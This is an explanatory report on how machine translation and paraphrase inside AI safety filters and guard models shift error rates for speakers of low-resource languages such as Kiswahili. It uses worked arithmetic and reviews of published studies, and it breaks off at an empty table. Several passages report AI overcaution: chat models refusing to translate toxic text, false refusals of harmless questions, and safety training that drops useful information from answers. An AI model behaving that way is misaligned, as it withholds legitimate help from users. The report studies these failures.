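# Who bears the costs when AI safety layers rely on translation and paraphrase

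## Where translation and paraphrase enter a safety system

Online services and AI chatbots check much of the text that passes through them for harmful content, such as threats, hate speech or requests for help with a crime. A safety layer is any component that screens, blocks or rewrites what users send to a service or what an AI model answers. Some safety layers are small classifiers that give every comment on a social network a toxicity score. Others are guard models, which are separate models that label a message to a chatbot, or the chatbot's answer, as safe or unsafe. Most safety layers work best in English. To cover other languages, developers translate messages into English and check the English version, or translate English training examples into other languages. Some systems also paraphrase a message before checking it, whatever its language. Each of these steps can change the text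 the decision is based on.

### Why English came first

English accounts for 63.7% of websites, although only 16% of the world's population speaks it. *Lost in Translation* (Nicholas and Bhatia, 2023), a report for the Center for Democracy & Technology, a digital-rights group, traces that imbalance to British colonial language policy and then to American companies, which offered their services worldwide without investing comparably in their new users' languages. Research has also focused on English. Among papers that the Association for Computational Linguistics published between May 2022 and January 2023, 311 abstracts mentioned English and 27 mentioned German, the second most mentioned language.

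A safety classifier learns from examples that people have labelled harmful or harmless. *Toward Better Automated Content Moderation in Low-Resource Languages*, a 2023 commentary by Nicholas and Bhatia, reports that around 2018 social media companies generally trained a separate classifier for each language and each type of harm. Many then moved to multilingual language models, which learn from text in dozens of languages at once and need only a little further training for a particular task. Such a model can apply associations learned from English to other languages. If it has linked the Turkish *yağmur* to "rain" and *şemsiye* to "umbrella", it can link the two Turkish words to each other even with little Turkish text. But a model that carries over the English association of doves with peace may miss that *uso*, the Basque word for dove, is also used as a homophobic insult.

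Datasets made for AI safety have the same skew. Röttger, Pernisi and colleagues (2024), in *SafetyPrompts*, reviewed 144 open datasets published between June 2018 and December 2024 and found that 113 were only in English. Together, 143 of the datasets cover 31 languages. The remaining one covers 106 because its makers automatically translated English test cases.

A low-resource language is one with little digital text or labelled data for training models, however many people speak it. *Translate, then Detect* (2025), a study from Meta and two universities, measures resources by the number of documents in FineWeb2, a large collection of web text: about 428 million in German, 36 million in Thai and 280,000 in Amharic. Classifications vary. Bengali, with some 230 million native speakers, often counts as low-resource, but Nicholas and Bhatia put it in a middle class and list Swahili (Kiswahili)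 as low. Mustafa and Wu (2026), in *Evaluating Multilingual Safety Benchmarks for Low-Resource Languages in the Majority World*, distinguish three shortages that the label covers: too little text to train on, too few tests designed for the language, and too few institutions and annotators to produce either. A language can therefore have a fair amount of text but no safety test written by a native speaker.

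### Four uses of translation and rewording

Translation is used most visibly at run time. In a translate-first pipeline, the safety layer machine-translates each incoming message into a pivot language, nearly always English, and classifies the translation. This is practical because one good English classifier can then serve every language the translator covers. Researchers call this "translate-test", a confusing name because "test" refers to the moment of use, not evaluation.

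Translation can also happen during training, when developers machine-translate English safety examples and train a guard model on the result ("translate-train"). The translated text usually keeps the original label. If an English sentence was labelled "unsafe", its Hindi version gets the same label, as in *IndicGuard* (2026), and nobody has to check whether the Hindi sentence is still unsafe. If the translation softens an insult, the model learns that a mild sentence is abusive. Developers know of this problem. *CREST* (2025) acknowledges that translation may lose cultural cues and so affect how toxic a text appears, and *HaloGuard 1.0* (2026) instructs its translator to write as a native speaker would.

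Safety testers also rely on translation. In *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages*, Vij, Chua and colleagues (2026) describe an exercise that Singapore's AI safety institute led with partners from Kenya, Japan and other countries. They translated English test prompts into nine languages, including Kiswahili, and had native speakers check the translations. They still concluded that literal translation is insufficient, partly because English personal names stayed in some prompts and turned them into mixed-language text. Cruder errors get through when nobody checks the translations. In *Scaling Multilingual Safety and Reasoning Evaluation through Reasoning-Guided Translation*, Al Sahili, Patras and Purver (2026) translated seven English test collections into 11 languages and found that 1.2% of the audited items still had their content in English, although the output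 had passed every format check. If a Bengali safety test includes such items, its score partly reflects how the model responds to English.

Safety systems can also reword text within a single language. Some defences against jailbreaks (prompts worded to get round a model's safety training) first have a model paraphrase or summarise the prompt, on the theory that an attack that depends on exact wording will fail once reworded. Others use back-translation. This usually means translating a text into another language and back, but in one jailbreak defence it means inferring a prompt from the model's answer and then judging the inferred prompt.

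Other rewriters work on tone. Dan, Beniwal and Hartvigsen (2026), in *A Survey of Toxicity Detection and Mitigation Strategies for Multilingual Language Models*, describe systems that replace a toxic sentence with a neutral one. Developers score the output on whether a classifier rates it harmless, whether it keeps the original meaning and whether it reads fluently. An output can be rated harmless but change the meaning, and a service that uses it then attributes to the writer something they didn't say.

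### One message through a translate-first pipeline

Suppose a parent in Mombasa asks a chatbot: *Dawa gani nzuri ya kuua mbu chumbani kwa mtoto?* The parent wants to know what works well against mosquitoes in a child's bedroom. The message is invented, as are the translations and scores that follow, but the word *dawa* really is ambiguous. It can mean medicine, a drug, or a household chemical such as insecticide.

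The pipeline begins with language detection. A program guesses the language from the spelling and words, which is harder when the message is short. If it guesses wrong, the translator treats the text as the wrong language. If it mistakes the text for English, the pipeline may skip translation and pass raw Kiswahili to an English classifier. Code-switching, the mixing of languages within one message or conversation, also makes detection harder. The same parent might well have written *Dawa gani poa ya kuua mbu kwa room ya mtoto?*, with an English noun in the middle. Nicholas and Bhatia reported that for many low-resource languages around 95% of web text carries the wrong language label. That figure comes from searching the whole web, where a rare language is so scarce that text mislabelled as that language can far outnumber the real examples, so it doesn't measure how often a chatbot's detector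 fails. On a service with many Kenyan and Tanzanian users, much more of the text is in Kiswahili, so a Kiswahili label is much more likely to be right.

The system then translates the question. A good translation would be "What is a good insecticide for mosquitoes in a child's bedroom?" A clumsier one would be "Which drug is good for killing mosquitoes in the child's room?" If the translator does not recognise *mbu*, perhaps because the parent mistyped it, the output could be "Which drug is good for killing in the child's room?" Translation may also make a threat look harmless, for example by turning a local idiom into an English remark about the weather.

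Chat models used as translators also have a failure specific to them. *Translate, then Detect* reports that models with safety training sometimes refuse to translate toxic text. The classifier then has no translation to check, so engineers must decide in advance whether to block such messages or let them through. Blocking them penalises anyone whose harmless message triggered a refusal, but the alternative lets the messages that looked most toxic go unchecked.

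The third step is classification. The English classifier gives each text a score between 0 and 1, based only on the translation. Suppose it gives the good translation 0.04, the clumsy one 0.35 and the broken one 0.91. The last score is reasonable for the text the classifier received, so its developers would not find this problem by testing it on English.

The last step is the decision. The operator sets a threshold, and the system flags any message that scores above it. Only the broken translation leads to a block at a threshold of 0.5, but the clumsy one does too at 0.3, so a cautious operator turns small losses in translation quality into blocked messages. The parent learns that the question broke the rules, but nothing in the Kiswahili sentence explains why. An appeal may not help, because a reviewer who reads only the English version would probably uphold the block. Dan and colleagues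 conclude from this kind of error propagation that designers should treat translation as a choice with consequences rather than as neutral preparation of the text.

### Judging the original instead

Direct classification skips the first two steps and sends the Kiswahili sentence straight to a classifier that accepts Kiswahili, so no translation can drop *mbu* or narrow the meaning of *dawa*. The result then depends on what the classifier has learned. If it was trained on few labelled Kiswahili examples, it may fall back on associations from English, in which *kuua* is close to "kill" and *mtoto* is close to "child", and it may still flag the parent.

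The number of languages a classifier supports is weak evidence of how well it works in each one. One of the classifiers in *Translate, then Detect* nominally supports 102 languages, but its training data on toxicity came from a single source, the Jigsaw collection of online comments. Classifying a message in its original language also doesn't always avoid translation errors. A guard model that judges Kiswahili directly may have been trained on translated data, in which case it has already learned from the translator's errors.

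Examples written by native speakers would avoid both problems, but they cost more. Mustafa and Wu cite a 28-language toxicity dataset whose makers paid professionals $19 to $54 an hour to recreate prompts in each language. Neither design is better in principle, and experiments would have to show which one makes fewer errors for a given language.

### Errors, and how to count them

The blocked mosquito question is a false positive, a harmless message that a safety layer flags as harmful. A miss is a harmful message that the layer lets through, such as a death threat in Kiswahili that reaches its target because the translation makes it sound like a joke. In a false refusal, the chat model rather than a filter declines a harmless request, as when it tells the parent that it cannot help with killing.

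Moving the threshold reduces one kind of error but increases the other. Suppose three harmless messages score 0.10, 0.45 and 0.60, and two harmful ones score 0.55 and 0.80. A threshold of 0.5 catches both harmful messages and produces one false positive. A threshold of 0.7 removes the false positive but misses the harmful message that scored 0.55.

To compare classifiers without choosing a threshold, researchers often report the area under the curve (AUC). The curve plots the share of harmful messages flagged against the share of harmless messages flagged at every threshold. The AUC is the chance that the classifier scores a random harmful message above a random harmless one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect. The five messages above make six harmful–harmless pairs, and the harmful message scores higher in five of them, so the AUC is 5/6, or about 0.83.

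AUC does not measure how often a service wrongly blocks speakers of low-resource languages. Suppose translation from Kiswahili adds 0.10 to every score because translated text reads a little more harshly. The order of the messages stays the same, and so does the AUC. But at a threshold of 0.5, two of the three harmless messages are now false positives instead of one. Two languages can therefore have the same AUC even though the service wrongly blocks speakers of one twice as often as speakers of the other.

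### What speakers stand to lose

The harm in the mosquito example is being wrongly blocked, and false refusals are the same kind of harm. Milder forms are hard to spot. Yoon, Park and Ritter (2026) show in *Who Pays More for Safety?* that safety training can also make a chat model leave useful information out of its answer to a harmless question, which a count of refusals would miss. Researchers have also studied this kind of harm less often. Of the 27 safety benchmarks that Mustafa and Wu reviewed, only five systematically measure how often systems reject harmless text.

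When a safety filter misses harmful content, it fails to protect the person whom a threat or slur targets, or the user who receives a dangerous answer. Yoon and colleagues found that, in several of the models and languages they tested, speakers got weaker protection than English speakers and also lost more helpfulness, which they call a double penalty.

A third cost is that the system changes the user's meaning. This happens when it passes on a reworded message or answers a translated question that differs from the one the user asked, and it can happen even when the system flags nothing.

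Translation also adds expense and delay. Al Sahili and colleagues chose a translation model with a projected bill of about 97 dollars for their whole collection, or roughly 0.4 cents per item. In their trial, it took a median of 10.9 seconds per item, while a faster model took 3.4 seconds but would have cost about 145 dollars. They were preparing tests offline, and some items were long conversations or mathematics problems, so a live filter for short messages should need less time. But a translate-first pipeline still delays every message it translates, and the operator pays for each translation.

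## How a noisy translation step changes error rates

The mosquito question failed because the translator dropped one word. Most translations lose less than that, and such small losses rarely change a decision, but across thousands of messages they push some scores over the threshold and others under it. The number that cross depends on the threshold and on how well the classifier still separates harmless from harmful text.

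### One classifier, before and after translation

Signal detection theory, which psychologists use to study how people notice faint signals, offers a simple model. *Beyond detection rate*, a paper on sustained attention, describes the basic version, in which the scores of cases with a signal and cases without one form two overlapping curves. For a safety layer, the signal is harm, and the threshold corresponds to the observer's criterion for reporting a signal.

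Suppose the scores of harmless and harmful English messages follow bell curves (normal distributions) of equal width. Measured in standard deviations, harmless messages average 0 and harmful ones average 3. A threshold of 2.33 flags 1% of harmless messages. It also flags 75% of harmful ones, because it lies 0.67 below their average.

Now suppose that translation from Kiswahili blunts harmful messages, for example by softening insults, so that they average 2 instead of 3. The same threshold still flags 1% of harmless messages but catches only 37% of harmful ones. To catch 75% again, the operator has to lower the threshold to 1.33, and then it flags about 9.2% of harmless messages. For 100,000 messages in each language, of which 500 are harmful, the counts are:

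| Language and threshold | Harmful messages missed | Harmless messages flagged |
|---|---|---|
| English, 2.33 | 125 | 995 |
| Kiswahili, 2.33 | 314 | 995 |
| Kiswahili, 1.80 | 210 | about 3,600 |
| Kiswahili, 1.33 | 125 | about 9,200 |

The three Kiswahili rows use the same translator and classifier and differ only in the threshold. Keeping it at 2.33 lets through 189 more threats and insults than in English, many of them presumably aimed at other Kiswahili speakers. Lowering it to 1.33 restores the English level of protection but blocks some 8,200 more harmless messages from Kiswahili speakers. At the lowest Kiswahili threshold, only 4% of flagged messages are harmful, compared with 27% in English.

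An operator could choose between these rows by weighing how bad a false alarm is against how bad a miss is. *Decision making from economic and signal detection perspectives* makes the same comparison for someone deciding whether to cycle to work when it might rain. At the English threshold, lowering the threshold slightly flags about 17 harmless messages for each additional harmful one it catches, so an operator who stops there is in effect treating a miss as 17 times as bad as a false alarm. For Kiswahili, the same ratio gives a threshold of 2.24, which misses 297 harmful messages and flags about 1,250 harmless ones. Lowering the threshold to 1.33 makes sense only if a miss is about 100 times as bad as a false alarm. An operator who weighed errors the same way in both languages would therefore unintentionally leave Kiswahili speakers with much weaker protection.

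### Noise and shift

In the example, translation affected only harmful messages. It could also add random error to every score, or raise or lower all the scores of a language by the same amount. Medical statisticians have worked out what each kind of error does, because a blood test can be imprecise or wrongly calibrated in the same ways. Luijken, Groenwold and colleagues (2019), in *Impact of predictor measurement heterogeneity across settings*, write the distorted measurement as a constant, plus a multiple of the original, plus random error. For bell-shaped scores the AUC is then

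AUC = Φ( (m₁ − m₀) / √(s₁² + s₀²) ),

where m₁ and m₀ are the average scores of harmful and harmless messages, s₁ and s₀ are their standard deviations, and Φ gives the share of a standard bell curve below a value. A constant added to every score cancels out of m₁ − m₀, which is why the AUC did not register the uniform rise of 0.10 in the earlier example. Random error increases s₁ and s₀, so it lowers the AUC.

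In English, the formula gives an AUC of 0.98. If random translation errors make both curves one and a half times as wide, the AUC falls to 0.92, the same as when the harmful average drops from 3 to 2. But the two cases differ at an unchanged threshold of 2.33. With the wider curves, the filter flags 6% of harmless messages instead of 1% and catches 67% of harmful ones instead of 75%, so speakers face more of both errors. If the operator raises the threshold until only 1% of harmless messages are flagged, the catch rate drops to 37%, the same as when the harmful average drops to 2.

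Fosgate (2006), in *Non-differential measurement error does not always bias diagnostic likelihood ratios*, found the same pattern in a simulation that added artificial error to real results from a brucellosis test in cattle and water buffalo. Moderate random error reduced the AUC from 0.973 to 0.959, and twice as much error reduced it to 0.933. Shifting the measurements with moderate error up or down left the AUC at 0.959.

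Translation error that differs between harmful and harmless messages can make detection harder or easier. Luijken and colleagues make the same point about error that differs between patients with and without a disease. For example, a translator that made insults harsher but left harmless text unchanged would make the insults easier to detect.

When translation shifts every score by the same amount, error rates change only because the threshold stays fixed. If translation raises every Kiswahili score by 1, the English threshold flags 9.2% of harmless messages and catches 95% of harmful ones. If it lowers every score by 1, the filter flags only 0.04% of harmless messages but catches only 37% of harmful ones. In either case, moving the Kiswahili threshold by the same amount as the scores exactly restores the English rates of 1% of harmless messages flagged and 75% of harmful ones caught. An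 auditor who measured only the 37% catch rate couldn't tell this correctable case from the one in the table.

The language of a text can change its toxicity score. *Toxic Bias* (2023) examines the tendency of Perspective API, a widely used toxicity-scoring service, to rate German as more toxic. Researchers had used those scores to compare countries, and one group had concluded that German and Portuguese messages about the QAnon conspiracy theory were more toxic than English ones. *From One to Many* (2024) reports a small controlled check in which 50 clearly toxic English sentences were machine-translated. Average scores were higher in German and Portuguese, and 34 of the 50 sentences scored higher in Portuguese than in English. Because every sentence was toxic, the check can't show whether harmless Portuguese text also scores too high. Script can have a similar effect when a guard model reads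 the untranslated text. *HaloGuard 1.0* describes training data built to stop non-Latin script from raising the "unsafe" score by itself.

An auditor needs to compare scores across languages as well as within them to tell a shift from lost separation. *Nuanced Metrics for Measuring Unintended Bias with Real Data for Text Classification* (Borkan, Dixon and colleagues, 2019) proposes measures that do this for comments mentioning different social groups. One is the AUC between harmless comments that mention a group and harmful comments that don't. When Kiswahili scores are shifted up by 1, the equivalent AUC between harmless Kiswahili text and harmful English text is 0.92, while the AUC within Kiswahili stays at 0.98. The lower cross-language figure shows the shift, and the high figure within Kiswahili shows that a separate threshold would work.

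### Why a new threshold cannot restore lost separation

Changing a threshold doesn't change how messages are ranked, so once translation has mixed harmless and harmful messages together, every threshold leaves more errors of one kind or the other. Hardt, Price and Srebro (2016), in *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning*, explain this using the ROC curve, which the AUC summarises. If two groups have the same curve but the same threshold puts them at different points on it, separate thresholds can equalise both error rates. If one group's curve lies below the other's, separate thresholds can equalise one rate but not both.

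An operator who wanted both the false positive rate and the catch rate to be equal across languages would have to make the English filter as bad as the Kiswahili one, by replacing some of its decisions with random ones. In the example, both filters would then have a 1% false positive rate and a 37% catch rate. Hardt and colleagues see an advantage in this, because the operator, rather than the badly served group, now bears the burden of poor classification and has a reason to improve it. A less drastic rule would equalise only the false positive rate, at 1%, and accept catch rates of 75% for English and 37% for Kiswahili.

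Recent measurements show both problems. Du, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Lost in Translation, Not in Confidence*, tested 25 models that give a probability for each possible answer, on tasks including content safety, in 14 languages. They set each model's confidence threshold so that the answers it accepted in English were 95% accurate. In Tamil the same threshold gave 90%, so the error rate among accepted answers doubled. Confidence also predicted which answers were right less well in Tamil (AUC 0.853) than in English (0.895). A new threshold for Tamil could restore 95% accuracy, but only 60% of answers then passed it, compared with 85% in English. These models read Tamil directly, so confidence can be worse at separating right answers from wrong ones in some languages even without a translator at run time.

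Recovering the separation requires information that the score no longer contains. *Why Is My Classifier Discriminatory?* (2018) argues more generally that when noise differs between groups, part of the resulting gap has little to do with the choice of model or the amount of training data, and that measuring additional variables may be the only way to reduce that part. In a translate-first pipeline, the obvious variable to add is the original message.

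### Two steps that can each fail

Bell curves suit a translator that makes many small errors, but when a translator is usually right and occasionally badly wrong, it is easier to count failures at each step. Let k be the share of harmful messages whose harm survives translation, and c the share of those faithful translations that the classifier catches. If the steps fail independently, the translation preserves the harm and the classifier catches it in k × c of cases. With k = 0.9 and c = 0.75, that is 67.5%. If a language detector must also succeed, which it does 95% of the time, the figure drops to 64%.

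*Aggregating multiple test results to improve medical decision-making* gives the same product for two medical tests that must both come back positive. With medical tests, the rule has a compensating benefit, because a healthy patient needs two false alarms to get a wrong diagnosis. A translate-first pipeline has no such benefit. The translator offers no second opinion on whether a message is harmful, and its mistakes go straight to the classifier. Suppose translation makes a share a of harmless messages look harmful, and the classifier flags those as readily as real harm. If f is its false positive rate on faithful translations, the pipeline's false positive rate is

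(1 − a) × f + a × c.

If f = 1%, c = 75% and only 2% of harmless messages are garbled in this way, the share of harmless messages wrongly blocked rises from 1% to 2.5%.

The assumption that each step fails independently is doubtful. *Estimating Performance of Pipelined Spoken Language Translation Systems* tested it on a system that recognised speech, analysed it and translated it. The error rate in the analysis step was about 3.5 times as high for utterances the recogniser had got wrong as for those it had got right. Sentences that are hard to hear are also hard to translate, so the steps fail on many of the same sentences, and multiplying their accuracies seriously overstates the total error. Slang and coded insults could produce the same overlap in a safety layer.

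Veterinary researchers handle such overlap by adding a covariance term to the product, as *Estimation of the sensitivity and specificity of two serum ELISAs* does for tests on sheep. In the example of 0.9 and 0.75, the share of harmful messages caught could be as high as 75%, if the classifier would have missed every message that translation spoils, or as low as 65%, if the two steps never fail on the same message. The accuracy of each step therefore isn't enough to determine how well a pipeline works, so someone has to test the whole chain.

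### Where the model is idealised

The separations of 3 and 2 are invented, but they are fairly close to what published results suggest. *Translate, then Detect* includes a direct Russian classifier with an AUC of 0.97 and a direct multilingual classifier with an AUC of 0.88 on Amharic. If their scores followed bell curves of equal width, the separations would be about 2.7 and 1.7. The multilingual classifier also reached only 0.88 on Spanish, so scarce data can't fully explain its lower AUC on Amharic.

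Real scores seldom form bell curves, and a 1% false positive rate depends on the far end of the curve for harmless messages. A few garbled messages there can matter more than the average quality of translation. The model also requires reliable labels for which messages are harmful. Borkan and colleagues warn that their own measures need such labels too, and that they aren't available everywhere. Reliable labels are least likely to be available where few annotators speak the language.

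Equally good translators wouldn't guarantee equal errors either. *Feature Noise Induces Loss Discrepancy Across Groups* (2019) studied models that predict a number rather than a yes or no, and found that the same amount of noise for everyone can produce unequal losses when groups differ in their averages or variances. The counts in the table also treat messages as separate events. If a translator always mishandles one dialect or one common word, the 9,200 false positives could fall repeatedly on the same few hundred people.

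### When languages differ in how much harm they contain

So far both languages have had the same share of harmful messages. When the shares differ, equal treatment in one sense can rule out equal treatment in another, even with a perfect translator. Two papers proved this during a dispute over COMPAS, a tool that American courts use to estimate whether defendants will reoffend. ProPublica had found that Black defendants who did not reoffend were nearly twice as likely as white ones to be rated high risk. Defenders of the tool replied that a high rating was equally reliable for both groups.

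Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016), in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, consider scores meant as probabilities and set three conditions. In terms of languages, they are:

- Calibration within groups: of the messages in each language that receive a score v, a fraction v are harmful.
- Balance for the negative class: harmless messages have the same average score in both languages.
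- Balance for the positive class: harmful messages have the same average score in both languages.

All three conditions can hold together only if prediction is perfect or both languages have the same share of harmful messages. Let x be the average score of harmless messages, y the average score of harmful messages, and p the share of messages that are harmful. Calibration makes the average score in each language equal to p, so (1 − p)x + py = p. The other two conditions require x and y to be the same in both languages. If p is 0.5% in English and 2% in Kiswahili, the only solution is x = 0 and y = 1, which is perfect prediction.

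Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, proves a related result for yes-or-no decisions:

FPR = p/(1 − p) × (1 − PPV)/PPV × (1 − FNR).

FPR is the false positive rate, FNR is the miss rate, and PPV, or precision, is the share of flagged messages that are harmful. If p differs between two groups and an imperfect classifier has the same precision for both, then its false positive rate, its miss rate, or both must differ between the groups.

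Suppose a filter screens 100,000 messages in each language, of which 500 are harmful in English and 2,000 in Kiswahili, perhaps because of a campaign of abuse. If translation doesn't reduce the filter's accuracy, it flags 1% of harmless messages and catches 75% of harmful ones in both languages. Then 27% of the English flags are correct, compared with 60% of the Kiswahili flags. Lowering the Kiswahili threshold to about 1.65 brings that 60% down to 27%. The filter then catches 91% of harmful Kiswahili messages but flags 4.9% of harmless ones, nearly five times the English rate.

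The theorems don't determine which kind of equality an operator should choose. Kleinberg and colleagues expressly decline to recommend one, and Chouldechova calls fairness "a social and ethical concept, not a statistical one". The theorems also don't rule out every compromise. *A Possibility in Algorithmic Fairness* (2020) shows that calibrated scores are compatible with equal error rates in the final decisions if designers impose the two requirements on separate outputs. *Revisiting Fairness Impossibility with Endogenous Behavior* (2026) finds that equal error rates and equal precision can both hold when people change their behaviour in response to the rule.

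Near-equality may be enough in practice. Bell, Bynum and colleagues (2023) found in *The Possibility of Fairness* that many models come close to equal false positive rates, miss rates and precision if a small margin of error is acceptable, even when the groups differ moderately. This is less reassuring for rare harms, because the shares of 0.5% and 2% differ by only 1.5 percentage points but produced a 33-point difference in precision at equal error rates.

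The gap between the two languages in the earlier table came entirely from translation, and a better translator would reduce both misses and false positives. The theorems don't justify the losses in that table, because both languages had 500 harmful messages in 100,000, and neither proof rules out equal treatment when the rates are the same.

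## Experiments that translate messages into English before checking them

An operator who serves Thai or Amharic speakers needs to know whether checking the original message or an English translation makes fewer errors. *Translate, then Detect* compared the two approaches in 17 languages.

### The test in 17 languages

The researchers used ten public datasets of online comments and posts that human annotators had labelled as toxic or not. People wrote every text, so the datasets contain no machine-translated messages. By number of documents in FineWeb2, the languages ranged from Russian, with 605 million, down to Amharic.

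The study used five models to translate the messages into English: NLLB, a dedicated translation model; the chat models GPT-4o, Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 3 4B; and a copy of the Llama model that the researchers had trained further on translation. English toxicity classifiers scored the translations, while classifiers that accept the original language scored the untranslated text. The study compared the pipelines by AUC.

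Whether translation won depended on the alternative. A classifier trained on French social media posts has matching data when it judges more posts from the same collection, but not when it judges French video comments. Most languages have no classifier with matching data, so an operator would have to take one off the shelf. Against off-the-shelf classifiers, the best translated pipeline had the higher AUC in 13 of 16 languages. Against classifiers with matching data, it won in 3 of 7. These are the best results of each kind for ten of the languages:

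| Language | Original text, off-the-shelf classifier | Original text, matching data | Translated into English |
|---|---|---|---|
| Russian | 0.81 | 0.97 | 0.90 |
| German | 0.67 | 0.81 | 0.82 |
| Spanish | 0.88 | 0.92 | 0.91 |
| Turkish | 0.75 | 0.94 | 0.96 |
| Arabic | 0.92 | – | 0.89 |
| Ukrainian | 0.64 | – | 0.85 |
| Thai | 0.57 | – | 0.67 |
| Hindi | 0.46 | – | 0.44 |
| Kannada | 0.42 | – | 0.45 |
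| Amharic | – | 0.88 | 0.99 |

Translation raised the AUC over an off-the-shelf classifier by 0.21 in both Ukrainian and Turkish. Where matching data existed, the two approaches were usually within 0.02 of each other. Russian was an exception, because its own classifier did much better than translation. Amharic was another exception, and an odd one, because it had the least web text but the highest AUC in the study.

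The way the researchers picked the best pipelines favours translation. They paired five translators with four classifiers that accept English, and reported whichever of the 20 combinations scored highest on the test itself. In Kannada, only one classifier could read the original, and the best of 20 attempts will often beat a single attempt by luck alone. When the researchers used the same multilingual classifier for both approaches, translation won in 12 of 16 languages, although they still chose the best translator for each language. Luck may therefore have inflated the gains, but it probably doesn't account for most of the wins.

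### Six languages in which neither approach worked

Four of the 13 wins mean very little, because *Translate, then Detect* reports AUCs below 0.5, worse than guessing, for both approaches in Kannada, Malayalam, Tamil and Telugu. Both approaches also scored below 0.5 in Hebrew and Hindi. In the other ten languages, translation did better in nine and worse only in Arabic. The study therefore makes a strong case for translating first in languages such as Ukrainian and Turkish, but it gives Tamil or Telugu speakers no reason to trust either approach.

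An AUC below 0.5 means that a pipeline tended to score harmless texts above toxic ones. Poor translation would push the AUC towards 0.5, not below it, so it probably doesn't explain why even the best of 20 combinations stayed below 0.5 in six languages. The evaluation may have read the labels in these datasets backwards. If so, the weakest pipeline would appear to be the best, and the comparison in those six languages would be meaningless. The winning translators fit this explanation. GPT-4o came first in nine of the 11 languages with AUCs above 0.5, but in none of the six below it, where a version of the much smaller Llama model always won.

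### Why translation seems to help both ends of the scale

The study also gives two answers, which appear to conflict, about which languages gain most from translation. One comes from comparing a fixed English classifier, applied to translations, with a fixed multilingual classifier, applied to the originals. In that comparison, translating helped more in languages with more web text. It also helped more where the estimated translation quality was higher, although that check covered only seven languages. Both trends were steeper for NLLB than for the chat models.

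The researchers then replaced the multilingual classifier with Llama 3.1 8B, prompted to label each text "toxic" or "not toxic". In this comparison, translation helped most in low-resource languages. Llama classified English translations more accurately than the original texts in six of seven such languages. The ordinary English classifier was even more accurate on the translations, also in six of the seven.

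The two results are compatible because a benefit is a difference between two scores, and the researchers had changed what they subtracted. Here is an example with invented accuracy scores:

| Method | Well-resourced language | Low-resource language |
|---|---|---|
| Translate, then classify | 0.85 | 0.65 |
| Multilingual classifier on the original | 0.75 | 0.62 |
| Chat model judging the original | 0.84 | 0.50 |

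Compared with the multilingual classifier, translation gains 0.10 in the well-resourced language and only 0.03 in the low-resource one. Compared with the chat model, it gains 0.01 and 0.15. The translated pipeline performs the same in both comparisons, and always worse for speakers of the low-resource language. Their gain is larger over the chat model because the chat model performs worse than the classifier in their language.

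Both findings need caution where they concern low-resource languages. The seven languages with the fewest web documents are Amharic and the six with AUCs below 0.5. Those six also make up half of the 12 languages behind the trend with the fixed classifiers. The benefit could look small in the lowest-resource languages because neither approach worked. If the labels were reversed, the chat model's apparent losses in those six languages would be wins.

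The researchers warn that translation could "increase performance disparities between better- and worse-resourced languages". Without matching data, translation raised the AUC from 0.67 to 0.82 in German and from 0.57 to 0.67 in Thai. The filter improved for speakers of both languages, but the gap between the two grew from 0.10 to 0.15.

### Translators that refuse

*Translate, then Detect* measured how often Llama 3.1 8B refused to translate a text by running every output through Minos, a model that estimates the probability that a text is a refusal. It counted an output as a refusal only if that probability was above 0.95, a strict limit meant to avoid mistaking real translations for refusals.

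Thai had by far the most refusals. The study's chart uses a scale marked up to 20% for Thai, 5% for eight other languages, including Hindi, Spanish and German, and 0.3% for the remaining eight, including Amharic, Tamil and Ukrainian. The accompanying text describes refusals as rarer in high-resource languages, which is hard to reconcile with the chart, where Spanish and German have more refusals than Amharic. The model may refuse less in Amharic because it recognises fewer Amharic insults, in which case a low refusal rate does not indicate good translation.

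Annotators then checked a sample of the outputs Minos had flagged, at least ten from each dataset they examined. All the sampled outputs in Thai and German were real refusals, compared with 75% in Malayalam, 70% in Ukrainian and 40% in Arabic. The automatic count therefore probably overstates refusals in Arabic.

Further training on translation examples reduced refusals in every language, and the retrained model translated every text in the annotators' sample. It also raised the AUC in 11 of 17 languages, mostly well-resourced ones that the pipeline already served best, but detection got worse in some low-resource languages.

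If the translator refuses to translate an insult and the pipeline passes on its reply, the English classifier receives a polite apology instead of the insult and will probably score it as harmless. An operator who looks only at the final scores would not notice the miss.

### X-Guard and its 132 languages

Upadhayay and Behzadan (2025), in *X-Guard*, built a complete translate-first pipeline with three modules. A language detector sends English text straight to the safety evaluator and everything else to a translation model, which handles mixed-language messages piece by piece. The evaluator, a three-billion-parameter language model, reads the English text, writes a short assessment and then labels the text safe or unsafe.

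For the test, the researchers took 500 English answers generated by a model without safety restrictions. A panel of other AI models had labelled the answers, and machine translation then turned them into the other languages, giving about 65,000 items. X-Guard was right on 97.2% of the English texts and 70.4% of the translated ones. Its results for safe and unsafe texts separately imply these error rates:

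| Error | English | Other languages |
|---|---|---|
| Harmless texts flagged | 1% | 23% |
| Harmful texts missed | 4% | 35% |

The 1% comes from only 227 harmless English texts, so the exact ratio between 1% and 23% is uncertain, but the gap is far too large to be chance. Both kinds of error rose steeply, which suggests that the scores became worse at separating harmful from harmless texts and did not just shift up or down.

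Upadhayay and Behzadan traced the low scores in several languages to translation failures. Their translation model originally covered about 50 languages, and they extended it to 132 with limited training data. They measured its quality with BLEU, which scores from 0 to 100 how closely a translation matches the wording of a reference version. After the extra training, the model averaged 39.7 in the original languages and 19.1 in the new ones. They suspect that adding so many languages at once also made the model worse at the original ones, and they describe the system as a proof of concept.

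A rough calculation shows how much translation may have failed. It runs the earlier arithmetic for two-step pipelines backwards. Assume that every translation is either good enough for the evaluator to reach its English accuracy, or so bad that the evaluator guesses and is right half the time. If u is the share of usable translations, then

0.972u + 0.5(1 − u) = 0.704,

so u is about 0.43. On this assumption, only 43% of the translations were usable. The separate error rates allow a version in which the evaluator need not flag exactly half of the spoiled texts. That version puts the usable share at 44% and has the evaluator flagging about 40% of the rest, whether harmful or not. Real translations can be partly usable, so these figures illustrate the scale of the problem and don't measure it.

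The machine-translated test set makes the results harder to interpret. Translating the English answers into, say, Maithili may have caused some of the damage before X-Guard received them, which would make the pipeline look worse than it is. But machine-translated text also lacks the slang, misspellings and local references of real messages, which would make the task easier. Upadhayay and Behzadan acknowledge that their system struggles with native slang and culturally specific harm, and this test would hardly reveal these weaknesses.

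### X-Guard against guards that read the original

Upadhayay and Behzadan also ran Llama Guard 3, Meta's open guard model, on the same test. It reads text in its original language and officially supports eight languages. The accuracy of its larger version, with eight billion parameters, compares with X-Guard's as follows:

| Language | X-Guard | Llama Guard 3 8B |
|---|---|---|
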